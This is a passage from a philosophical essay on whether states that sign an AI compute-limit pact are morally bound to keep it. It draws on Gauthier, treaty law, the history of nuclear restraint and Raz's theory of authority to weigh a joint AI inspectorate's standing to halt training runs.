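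Some experimental evidence supports the idea that visibility encourages cooperation. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models people who believe that others may notice when they decide to defect, perhaps by sensing their guilt. The model reproduces many patterns in how people behave in laboratory games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A government's decision to defect may be noticed in other ways, because officials leak and satellites can photograph data centres.

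### Objections to Gauthier's answer

Others can rely on a state's disposition only if it lasts, and a new government may not keep the old one's. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A party that has ruled for decades may be steadier, but its intentions are harder for outsiders to read. Institutions can partly make up for a state's lack of character. If A's legislature writes the compute limit into domestic law and its courts enforce it, a new leader can't break it just by deciding to, and B can read the law.

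Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's model by allowing for constrained maximisers who exploit one another by mistake. He concludes that Gauthier's argument works at most for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. When the others are choosing too, no one can treat their dispositions as fixed. Two rival states are the extreme case, because each is the other's entire population and both may be choosing their dispositions at the same time.

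When an agreement has more than two parties, a party may be unable to break it with cheats while keeping it with everyone else. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who have agreed not to take steroids, one of whom suspects a single competitor of cheating. He can't take steroids against that competitor and stay clean against the others, because they all run in the same race. Likewise, if A, B and a third state all accept a compute limit and A comes to suspect B of cheating, A can't exceed the limit in response to B and still keep its agreement with the third state.

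Another objection is that a disposition can be in someone's interest even when a particular act it leads to is not. Suppose an employer hires only people who have taken a pill that makes them unable to lie. If the job is good enough, it is rational to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that every truth a person tells afterwards is in her interest. Gauthier thought that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, by McClennen, examines this defence, which relies on evaluating the choice in advance, when the disposition still affects which chances to cooperate a person will get. By the time a state can cheat safely, its reputation has already brought it the pact. Its leaders can agree that it was wise to become trustworthy and still think that they would gain from a breach today. McClennen's idea of resolute choice suggests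 the reply that someone who drops each plan when it stops benefiting her will foreseeably do worse over her life than someone who carries her plans through. That is a reason to be resolute, but Hobbes's Foole, who thinks it rational to break agreements when he would gain by it, can accept that reason and still break this agreement before becoming resolute.

Gauthier's agreements also begin from what the parties already have, except that they must give up anything they gained by force or fraud. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning 1990) explains that Gauthier adapts a proviso from John Locke that forbids worsening another's situation except to avoid worsening one's own. Whether one has worsened another's situation depends on how the other would have fared in one's absence. In Gauthier's example, a fisherman dumps waste in a river and harms another downstream. A state whose reckless training endangers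 a country with no AI industry is like the polluter, since that country would not face that danger if the state did not exist. The proviso gives bystanders more protection than Hart's minimum did.

The proviso forbids making people's lives worse but does not require improving them. A poor country could not complain under it if A and B kept the medical benefits of AI for themselves, and a state that entered negotiations with most of the world's chips could use that advantage in the bargain. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that self-interest supports even the proviso. She asks why a party strong enough to prey on others would give up its advantage before bargaining starts, and concludes that Gauthier assumes morality instead of deriving it from self-interest. If she is right, he has not answered the Foole, who accepts only reasons of self-interest.

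Gauthier's constrained maximiser is also bound only by agreements that are roughly fair. If A had used its lead in chips to impose a limit that kept B permanently behind, Gauthier would not hold B to it. Hobbes would, just as he thought a weaker prince must keep the peace he made with a stronger one.

### Treaties, reliance and fair play

For states, the legal answer to the Foole is the principle *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. China has joined the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law.

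The principle is much older than the convention. Wehberg (1959), in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, found a religious basis for it in the Koran, which tells Muslims to keep obligations undertaken in the sight of God. Mediterranean peoples also thought contracts were under divine protection, but he says the Romans also saw that trade was impossible unless people kept them. So people came to the rule partly through self-interest. The rule is also a better candidate for Walzer's thin morality than any rule about AI, because different cultures reached it in their own ways.

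No treaty can be the source of the rule that treaties bind, since a state that doubted the rule would doubt that treaty too. The rule needs some other foundation, in custom or in morality. Suganami (1983), in *A normative enquiry in international relations*, used the rule as a test case for the claim that students of world politics can't leave moral questions to others. He asked whether Hart's natural necessity could support the rule, and contrasted his conclusions with the realist view that states have no real morality. As the discussion of Hart showed, necessity explains why states need a practice of keeping treaties, but the Foole asks why he should not profit from that practice by breaking a particular treaty.

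The law also requires a promise, but it doesn't have to be written. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a spoken assurance about Greenland that the Norwegian foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit could therefore bind the United States and China without a signed text, but only if both leaders meant to commit their countries. China's account contains advice from Xi but no promise.

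Even without law, an agreement can bind morally because one side has relied on it. When B promised to halt next year, it invited A to halt now. A did so and gave up two months of research. If B then races ahead, it has used A's trust to leave A worse off than if B had said nothing. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on wrongs of this kind. B's reasons for promising are irrelevant, because the wrong depends on what B led A to expect and what A did as a result.

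Reliance has limits as a basis for the duty between rivals. If A never believed B and kept a secret programme of its own, A did not rely on the promise. If A trusted only the inspectors, it relied only slightly on B's word, although it still gave up research because B had agreed to let them in. A party can also sometimes protect those who rely on its promise by warning them in time instead of keeping it. Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre had taken. He chose the period so that the parties could respond to a newcomer outside the agreement, but it would also give A time to recover if B left. Someone who thinks the duty rests entirely on reliance might say that B may leave whenever it likes after giving notice. A secret breach would still be wrong, because it gives no warning.

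The principle of fair play better explains why it is wrong to benefit secretly from other people's restraint. Hart proposed it in a 1955 essay, and Rawls developed it. Under this principle, when people limit their freedom under a common set of rules, those who benefit from their restraint owe them the same restraint. B is safer because A does not train dangerous models. If B secretly trains one, it gets that safety without showing A the same restraint.

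Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that others can't put you in their debt by giving you benefits you didn't ask for. If your neighbours take turns running a public entertainment system, you don't owe them a day of your time merely because you have enjoyed listening from your window. This is a good objection for a country that never signed the pact and becomes safer whether it wants to or not, but it doesn't help B, which asked for the pact and signed it. An obligation of fair play depends on the others doing their part and on the scheme being fair, so B would owe nothing on this ground to a partner that was cheating.

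### Does the motive weaken the duty?

An agreement made from self-interest still binds. A baker who contracts to supply a school with bread does it for money, but if flour becomes expensive, she can't excuse herself by saying that she never cared about the children. The school planned its meals around her promise and has no other supplier that morning. Most contracts and treaties are made from self-interest, and nobody could rely on them if a selfish motive cancelled the duty to keep them. Such a rule would also reward bad faith, because a state that signed a pact intending to break it would owe less than one that signed sincerely, though it deserved more blame.

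A self-interested motive does not by itself weaken the duty to keep an agreement. It can seem to, because such motives often accompany things that do weaken the duty, such as coercion, unfair terms or cheating by the other party. The motive also affects how far A should expect B to comply, and so how much inspection A should ask for. But B still has a duty to A to halt, even if A is right to distrust B.

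The purpose of a survival pact limits what the pact can require. Hobbes held that a promise not to defend oneself against force is void, because people make covenants to stay alive. Similarly, a pact that two states make in order to survive cannot sensibly oblige one of them to let the other destroy it. But this exception covers only a real threat to survival. A government that wants out because the restrictions have become harder to bear, or because it now expects to win, is asking to be released from the sacrifice it agreed to make.

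In the opening example, the inspectors order a company in A to halt a run for 30 days, and A's own experts think the test results are harmless. If they have convinced A's leaders, the wish to survive no longer gives A a reason to stop. But if B obeyed a similar order the year before, on the understanding that A would do the same, A owes it to B to halt the run, even if A signed only to protect itself and would not sign again today.

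## Did restraint between nuclear rivals become a moral norm?

Nuclear rivalry is the closest historical test of whether a shared fear of destruction can become a shared value. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons from 1949, but nobody has used one in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Rawls thought that people who keep a truce for long enough may come to keep it on principle. If any rival states have made that change, nuclear rivals should have.

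Nuclear restraint includes both not using the weapons and agreeing to limit them, though. No state has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals lapsed in February 2026.

### One sentence, from Geneva to Shenzhen

On 21 November 1985, after their first meeting in Geneva, US President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added in their joint statement that any conflict between them could be catastrophic and that neither side would seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985). The warning about catastrophe appeals to self-interest, but the promise not to seek superiority commits them to more, since a state that cared only about its own survival might still want to be ahead.

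The two leaders drew different conclusions from the statement. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a Washington research group, Gorbachev stressed its anti-war language at home and played down their quarrel over Reagan's planned missile defences, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory because he had kept those plans. In one speech, Reagan followed the same sentence with a prayer for a world without nuclear weapons, to be reached partly through "a reliable defense against them" (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media). Soviet leaders feared that this defence would let the United States strike first.

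Cuts in nuclear weapons followed the Geneva statement. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev called it their "solemn conviction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*. They also signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and START I followed in 1991. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the statement with helping make both treaties possible, though Gorbachev's need to cut military spending may explain as much. At the height of the Cold War, each side had about 12,000 warheads pointed at the other. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each to deploy 1,550, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

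On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the sentence in a joint statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China (2022). Moniz and Nunn (2022) pointed out in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* that the five had never affirmed it together before. Seven weeks after the joint statement, Russia invaded Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and he put his nuclear forces on alert. Albertson, Amato and colleagues write in *Strategy for a new nuclear age* that Russia routinely threatened nuclear use in the following years to limit Western support for Ukraine.

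All five states rely on threats of nuclear retaliation, so their pledge that nuclear war must never be fought can't have ruled out every threat. But Russia was using its threats to shield an invasion, which is hard to reconcile with a conviction that such a war must never be fought. In November 2022 the G20, with Russia among its members, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Putin continued to make threats but did not carry them out.

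The arms limits weakened over the same years. According to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026), inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and wanted a new one that included China. China refuses to join such talks because it has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*.

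Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that his country would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. This is close to Rawls's description of a modus vivendi. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way.

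In May 2026 the 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Russia's delegate had told them that his country still believed nuclear war should never be waged, as Sputnik's *Russia Convinced Nuclear War Must Never Be Unleashed* (2026) reported. But negotiators had already cut from the draft a direct call for Washington and Moscow to replace New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The number of usable warheads also rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, which cited the research institute SIPRI.

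The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen that November repeats the Geneva sentence as the last of its four points. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) also includes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, but unlike Reagan and Gorbachev, the three leaders do not renounce military superiority. They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Leaders have repeated the sentence through the collapse of the Soviet Union, a war in Europe and the end of arms control. Like the AI statements of 2026, it has rarely required them to give anything up, so it reveals little about their values.

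### A taboo or a tradition?

Decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons are better evidence. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons against each other. It explains less well why nuclear states accepted stalemate or defeat against opponents without them, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons had developed. On her account, leaders came to see these weapons as abhorrent and separate from all others, and believed that no civilised state would use them first. Some of her evidence comes from people who disliked the prohibition. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would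 somehow have to be destroyed, because it stopped them from treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul preferred the more modest word "tradition" to "taboo". A strict taboo forbids people even to contemplate an act, whereas nuclear states plan for, train for and threaten nuclear use. Paul thought that states refrain mostly because using the bomb would ruin their reputation, set a precedent that others might follow, and often achieve little. He expected the tradition to restrain leaders in most circumstances, but thought they might break it if the stakes were high enough.

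The two explanations are hard to separate because a leader's prudence may depend on other people's moral beliefs. A state that used the bomb would lose its reputation only if others condemned it, and many would do so because they thought the act was wrong. Eisenhower and Dulles didn't share the taboo, but other people's belief in it gave them a practical reason not to use the bomb.

Several kinds of evidence could still help to distinguish a taboo from a tradition based on prudence. If leaders privately reject nuclear use as wrong before anyone has weighed the consequences, even when it would be safe and militarily valuable, that favours Tannenwald's view. It would also help to know whether restraint varies with the expected benefits, because a taboo should not yield easily to them, as Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011) explains. The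 most decisive evidence would be how people reacted after a state used a nuclear weapon and gained from it. People who held a taboo would go on condemning the act, whereas a tradition based on prudence might collapse.

The private evidence is often ambiguous. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the American general Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert. He wrote in his memoirs that the results unnerved him because it would take many weapons to damage a single division, and that he showed the study to the defence secretary and then had it destroyed. His stated objection was practical, which fits Paul's account. But it may not have been his only one, since officers do not usually destroy a study merely because it finds that a weapon works badly.

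Tannenwald told Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that the most important restraint is people's view of nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones. New weapons could blur that distinction. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, considers accurate, low-yield bombs that might kill few civilians. If people object mainly to mass slaughter or high costs, such bombs could make nuclear use seem acceptable, but a taboo on all nuclear weapons would still forbid them. In an opinion article reposted as nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), the arms control advocate Joe Cirincione warned that an American policy review might bring back battlefield nuclear weapons, though he admitted little was known about it.

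### What people say in surveys

Political scientists have also tested the taboo by asking the public to consider using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a national sample of Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site. Both would kill the same number of civilians, but the odds of success varied between groups of respondents. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work as the conventional one.

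Most people preferred conventional weapons when nuclear weapons offered no military advantage, but many gave up that preference when they did. Most of those who still chose the conventional strike worried about setting a dangerous precedent and gave no moral objection, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011). These ordinary citizens' concern about precedent is also one of Paul's reasons for restraint.

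In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran a harsher experiment on a representative sample of Americans. It was modelled on President Harry Truman's choice over Hiroshima (Stanford News, 2017). In their scenario, Iran attacked an American warship, Congress declared war, and the president could either send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. One group was told the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and another was told two million. About 60 per cent approved of the strike in both cases, Sagan told an audience, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017).

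Respondents were less willing to choose the bombing themselves than to approve of a president's decision to order it. About 56 per cent would choose it if it killed 100,000 people, and about 48 per cent if it killed two million. The additional 1.9 million deaths therefore reduced support by only about eight percentage points. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* concluded that a majority put American troops and war aims ahead of foreign civilians.

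Americans are not unusual in this. In a 2022 study, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel were all more willing to support a nuclear strike when it promised greater military success. Russians may be more reluctant. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco reported in 2023 that Russians surveyed about an imagined war with NATO were much more opposed to nuclear strikes than to conventional ones. None of these four studies included Chinese respondents.

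### What voters can and cannot show about leaders

These results count against one version of the taboo, in which leaders hold back because voters would punish them. If about 60 per cent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that saved soldiers, voters' disapproval can't be the main reason presidents have refrained. The results do not show that the presidents themselves lacked a taboo. Leaders have been more restrained than many voters would require, so their restraint must come from their own convictions, fear of escalation or concern about foreign opinion.

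Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War crisis games played by American officials and found the players mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Officials know more than voters about what the weapons do, and they have imagined being responsible for the order, while survey respondents bear no responsibility. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that most of the survey experiments rely on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In an actual crisis, generals, allies and opposition politicians would argue in public, and some people would change their minds.

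Surveys of a country's own citizens also leave out foreigners, the audience that matters most in Paul's account. American planners wrote in 1950 that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would trouble many Americans and a larger share of people in other countries, particularly in Western Europe. Schwartz (2024) examines the neglected question of how foreigners would react. A president who expected public approval at home might still hold back for fear of losing allies.

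On balance, the non-use of nuclear weapons has become more than a bargain between enemies, because states have also refrained from using them against opponents that could not retaliate. Leaders seem to support non-use for mixed reasons, and the moral reasons are probably stronger among leaders than among their voters. Limits on arsenals have remained only a bargain.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

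This difference is discouraging for the example pact, because its compute limit restricts what A and B may build. The limit's nuclear counterpart is New START, which lapsed even though both governments still said that nuclear war must never be fought. Trump's demand to include China also suggests how an AI limit might fail. If a third state began to catch up, A or B could refuse to renew a pact that did not bind that state, and the third state could refuse to join until it had caught up.

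A nuclear attack harms the attacker mainly through retaliation, whereas an uncontrolled AI system could harm the state that built it without any enemy taking part. But it is far easier for a government to convince itself that its own engineers are careful than that a nuclear-armed enemy won't retaliate.

Nuclear weapons can also endanger their owners by accident, and this danger is more comparable to losing control of AI. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The agreement resembles the example pact's reporting duty, but a possible nuclear detonation is much easier to define than a loss of control over AI.

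With AI, the forbidden act is also harder to define. The American strategist Thomas Schelling thought that rivals could keep to a limit of "no nuclear weapons" without negotiating it, because the difference between some and none is obvious to everybody. A training run just over a compute limit is not obviously different from one just under it, and better methods will change which runs are dangerous. Few people will react to a breach of a limit that engineers revise every year with the horror they can feel at a burned city. The best candidates for an AI taboo are simpler acts, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi rejected that in 2024, but the rule against it takes much of its force from the nuclear taboo.

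Abstaining from AI would also mean giving up more. A government can leave its warheads in their silos for decades and lose nothing, but a company that stops training models loses customers. And campaigners against reckless AI have only forecasts to cite, whereas campaigners against the bomb could point to Hiroshima, whose survivors described what the bomb had done to them.

A and B could reasonably copy the routine work of New START. Under the treaty, Russia and the United States exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, and their officers inspected each other's missile bases. Hostile governments can evidently tolerate close inspection for years. But when a pandemic interrupted the visits, neither government valued them enough to make the concessions needed to restart them.

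## Would protecting states from catastrophe give a joint AI inspectorate authority over them?

The officers who inspected missile bases under New START could not give orders to either government, but the example pact's inspectors can order a state to halt a training run. A state that has signed the pact owes it to the other signatories to obey such an order. That is different from a duty to the inspectors themselves, and a state that never signed has not promised anyone that it will obey.

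The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do. This view, which he called the service conception of authority, is the most promising way to derive the inspectors' own right to give orders from an interest in survival, because it requires neither consent nor elections, which B may not hold. If A and B have reason to avoid a catastrophe, and would avoid it more reliably by obeying the inspectors, the inspectors seem to have authority over them.

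### What Raz required of an authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considered what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His main statement of his theory of authority, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), uses the example of an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours ask her where the boundary between their gardens runs. She should decide by considerations that already matter to their dispute, such as old maps, and not by which neighbour she likes. Once she has decided, they should follow her decision and stop arguing about the maps, because otherwise there was no point in asking her.

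The arbitrator's duty to decide by the neighbours' own reasons illustrates Raz's dependence thesis. Authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct and that bear on what those people should do. The inspectors may therefore halt a run in A because the model might kill A's people, but not because a delay would help B's companies.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that an official has authority over a driver is to show that the driver will probably conform better to the reasons that apply to her by accepting the official's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) gives the example of a speed limit. A driver who keeps to it will, over the years, drive more safely than one who works out the fastest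 safe speed for herself on every road.

According to the pre-emption thesis, an order should replace some of its recipient's other reasons, not be added to them and weighed alongside them. Raz analysed duties in the same way. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that a duty combines a reason to do something with a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. The driver may think that the road is empty and the speed limit too low, but the limit is supposed to settle those considerations.

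Raz allowed that a clear mistake might release people from an order, but he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. In a long sum, a small error may be obvious at a glance, while an error of thousands may be invisible until someone redoes the sum. If the inspectors confused two names and halted the wrong company's run, A could see the mistake without repeating their work. If they misread a complicated test, A could discover this only by redoing the whole evaluation, and the pact would be useless if A could refuse every order until it had done so.

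Raz's independence condition limits such authority to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would choose herself, but it matters that she makes the choice. It may likewise matter that a state decides for itself which languages its schools teach. The case for letting a state decide for itself whether a training run is safe is much weaker when the run could kill people abroad, because getting the answer right matters more than who gives it.

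### When A does better by obeying

To apply the normal justification thesis, we compare A's record when it decides alone with its record when it follows the inspectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of large training runs are dangerous. Working alone, A misses 40 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly halts 10 per cent of the safe ones. The inspectors miss 15 per cent of the dangerous runs but wrongly halt 15 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 runs, 100 will be dangerous and 1,900 safe.

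| | A decides alone | A follows the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs missed | 40 | 15 |
| Safe runs wrongly halted | 190 | 285 |
| All mistakes | 230 | 300 |

If A follows the inspectors, it lets through 25 fewer dangerous runs and halts 95 more safe ones. It does better if one missed dangerous run does more than 3.8 times (95 ÷ 25) as much harm as one wrongful halt. The inspectors make more mistakes in total than A does, but A can still have reason to obey them because their mistakes are less harmful.

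The threshold depends on how common dangerous runs are. If only 1 per cent of runs were dangerous, missing one would have to be about 20 times as bad as a wrongful halt. If only 0.1 per cent were, it would have to be about 200 times as bad. Two governments could therefore agree on the inspectors' skill and still disagree on their authority, because one thought dangerous runs were much rarer than the other did.

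These figures also create a difficulty for the pre-emption thesis. If A's experts and the inspectors make their mistakes independently, the inspectors will halt about 290 runs that A's experts would have approved, and only 34 of those runs will be dangerous. When A's experts object to a halt, as they do in the opening example, they will be right almost nine times out of ten. A should still obey in those cases if missing a dangerous run is more than about 7.5 times as bad as halting a safe one. But if it is, say, five times as bad, A would do better to halt a run only when its own experts agreed with the inspectors. Following the inspectors would still be better than ignoring them, but treating their orders as one consideration among others would be better still.

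Another reason for A not to give its own experts a veto is that B could not trust them. They might call a dangerous run safe because A wanted to win. B would then demand a veto for its own experts, and the pact would stop only the runs that each state was already willing to stop.

### Authority over one state but not another

On Raz's account, a body can have authority over only some people, and only on some questions. He suggested that a government might have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but not over an expert pharmacologist who knows more about medicines than its officials do.

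Suppose B's evaluators are better than A's, and miss 15 per cent of dangerous runs while halting only 5 per cent of safe ones. Following the inspectors would make B no safer and would lead it to halt three times as many safe runs. If skill at evaluation were all that mattered, the inspectors would have authority over A but not over B.

But B may have other reasons to obey. If it ignored the inspectors, A would probably do the same, and both would return to a race. B must therefore consider what would happen if it refused, as well as whether its own experts' judgement is better than the inspectors'. According to Star and Delmas, Raz thought the case for political authority rested largely on its ability to solve coordination problems and get people out of prisoner's dilemmas, so he thought a political body normally needs real power before it can be legitimate. An inspectorate that B defies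 can't protect A from B's runs, so A has less reason to obey it too, however good its evaluators are.

The inspectors' authority would also cover only certain subjects. It might extend to runs above the compute limit and to when a loss of control must be reported, but their skill in testing models would give them no authority over A's taxes or B's newspapers. If B's leaders feared that the inspectorate would use its position to change how they governed, they could point out that the grounds for its other orders gave it no authority to do so.

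### Who has to be able to know?

Raz was a realist about reasons, meaning that a person can have a reason without believing he has it. A president who calls AI risk a hoax may therefore have a strong reason to halt a training run. But Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise they could follow the right authority only by luck.

Kirby asks whether an authority's subjects must also believe that they have good reason to follow it, and finds passages in Raz that support each answer. If they must, a government could escape the inspectors' authority just by sincerely dismissing the danger. If they need not, leaders could be under an authority that they sincerely reject, which is hard to reconcile with Raz's claim that people who follow an authority are still relying on their own judgement.

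Even the weaker requirement, that A must be able to know, is hard to meet for AI. Nobody can wait for catastrophes to learn how many dangerous runs the inspectors miss. A and B could instead test both sets of evaluators on models in which engineers had deliberately hidden abilities, much as airports test screeners with fake bombs. The results would be informative only if the planted abilities resembled those that arise by accident. Without evidence of this kind, the figures in the table would be guesses, and A could reasonably say that it could not know whether it would do better by obeying.

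### Are the subjects states or people?

Raz wrote mainly about individuals and their governments. John Tasioulas, in *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010), applied Raz's test to the law between states and asked whether states would conform better to their reasons by following it. He used the independence condition to consider how far a state's freedom to run its own affairs could count against the authority of international law. In a 2009 article on that authority, subtitled "Lifting the State Veil", Samantha Besson held that a state's autonomy matters because of the autonomy of the individuals who make it up.

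When inspection protects state B's people but threatens its ruling party, whether the inspectors have authority over B can depend on whom "B" refers to. The party's leaders might do worse by obeying the inspectors, while the people would probably do better. If "B" means the people, the threat to the party would count against the inspectors' authority only if it also harmed the people.

Raz's own view of reasons favours the people over their rulers. Kirby explains that Raz thought all reasons for action come from what is valuable. On this view, a leader who wants to stay in power has a reason to do so only if some good would come of it, and survival counts because people's lives are valuable, not just because governments want it. The service conception therefore derives a right to rule from an interest in survival partly by assuming from the start that survival is valuable. A follower of Hobbes,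 who thinks that "good" only names what people want, would not accept that assumption.

Making people subject to the inspectorate raises other difficulties, because they are also subject to their own governments. *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2015) considers how to understand political authority when individuals belong to several collective bodies at once. The inspectors might order an engineer in A to stop training a model while her government orders her to continue. On Raz's account, each might have authority over her on different questions, so she has to ask which is the better guide to whether this model is safe to train, rather than which is generally legitimate.

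The inspectorate could also have authority over a state that never signed the pact. Kirby notes that consent is marginal in Raz's theory and can at most secure authority for a body that nearly qualifies without it. If a third state, C, evaluated its models badly and would do better by following the inspectors, it could come under their authority without consenting. Many of Raz's critics think political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community could supply one. C has no such bond with an inspectorate that A and B run.

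In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz raises the related objection that Raz's account misses the value of fair procedures if it considers only results. Tasioulas and others reply that people may have reason to want a fair procedure, and that Raz's test can include this reason with the rest. Scherz finds the reply plausible but thinks it leaves the account too vague, since Raz does not specify which reasons count. C's leaders could say that a vote in the inspectorate matters more to them than a slightly lower error rate, and they could not determine from the service conception alone whether they were right.

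### Darwall's financial adviser

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that doing better by obeying someone doesn't give that person a right to command. In his example, described in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011), Darwall has prudential reasons to save for retirement, which don't depend on any duty to support himself or others, and he would save more wisely if he did whatever a certain financial expert told him. The normal justification thesis seems to give her authority over him. But if he ignores her, he is foolish but doesn't wrong her, and she can't demand that he buy a pension.

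For Darwall, having authority means having the standing to hold someone accountable. If a man steps on your foot, you can demand that he move and complain if he refuses. Darwall thinks that neither superior knowledge nor predicted good results can create this standing by themselves. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he says that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. By analogy, if someone offered you a fortune to believe that the earth is flat, you would have a reason to wish you believed it, but no evidence that it was true. The benefits of treating the inspectors as an authority might likewise give A a reason to do so without showing that they are one.

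In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) agreed that the financial expert has no authority to give orders, and replied that she has authority only about what to believe. Once Darwall accepts her opinion about which pension fund is best, he knows as much about that choice as she does, and she no longer meets the normal justification thesis. According to McBride, Raz contrasted such cases with cases where an instruction coordinates people or makes a vague boundary precise. A law telling everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a new reason to keep left, rather than expert advice that the left is better.

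This reply works for the pension case, but it weakens the case for the inspectorate. If the inspectors are only better than A's experts at reading test results, A should believe them and then act on its own reasons. The error rates in the table would show that they are good advisers. Their right to give orders would have to come from settling questions that expertise alone can't settle, such as exactly where the compute limit lies, or whose verdict on a disputed run both states will act on. When the inspectors order a halt, A learns that the model may be dangerous, but the order itself also changes what A has reason to do, because B will stop its own runs on the same terms and will treat defiance as a breach.

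Raz also suggested that the faults in his account might be omissions, in which case a complete theory might need something like Darwall's idea of accountability, though he doubted that adding it would be an improvement. Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, goes further than Darwall and rejects the normal justification thesis both as a guide to whose orders a person should accept and as a test of a state's legitimacy.

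### If the reason is a duty to protect people

The objection is strongest when A's only reason to obey is self-interest. A patient who ignores his doctor's advice about his diet harms himself, and the doctor has no right to punish him. Raz could answer that the order is still more than advice, because it excludes some of A's reasons for carrying on. But a person can adopt a strict rule for his own good and owe nobody an apology when he breaks it.

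Now suppose the patient has a dangerous infection and goes to a crowded theatre. He has wronged the people he exposes, and they can hold him to account. A's training runs are more like the infection than the diet, because they could kill people in B and in countries outside the pact. So A's reasons for obeying the inspectors would include a duty not to endanger those people as well as a wish to protect its own.

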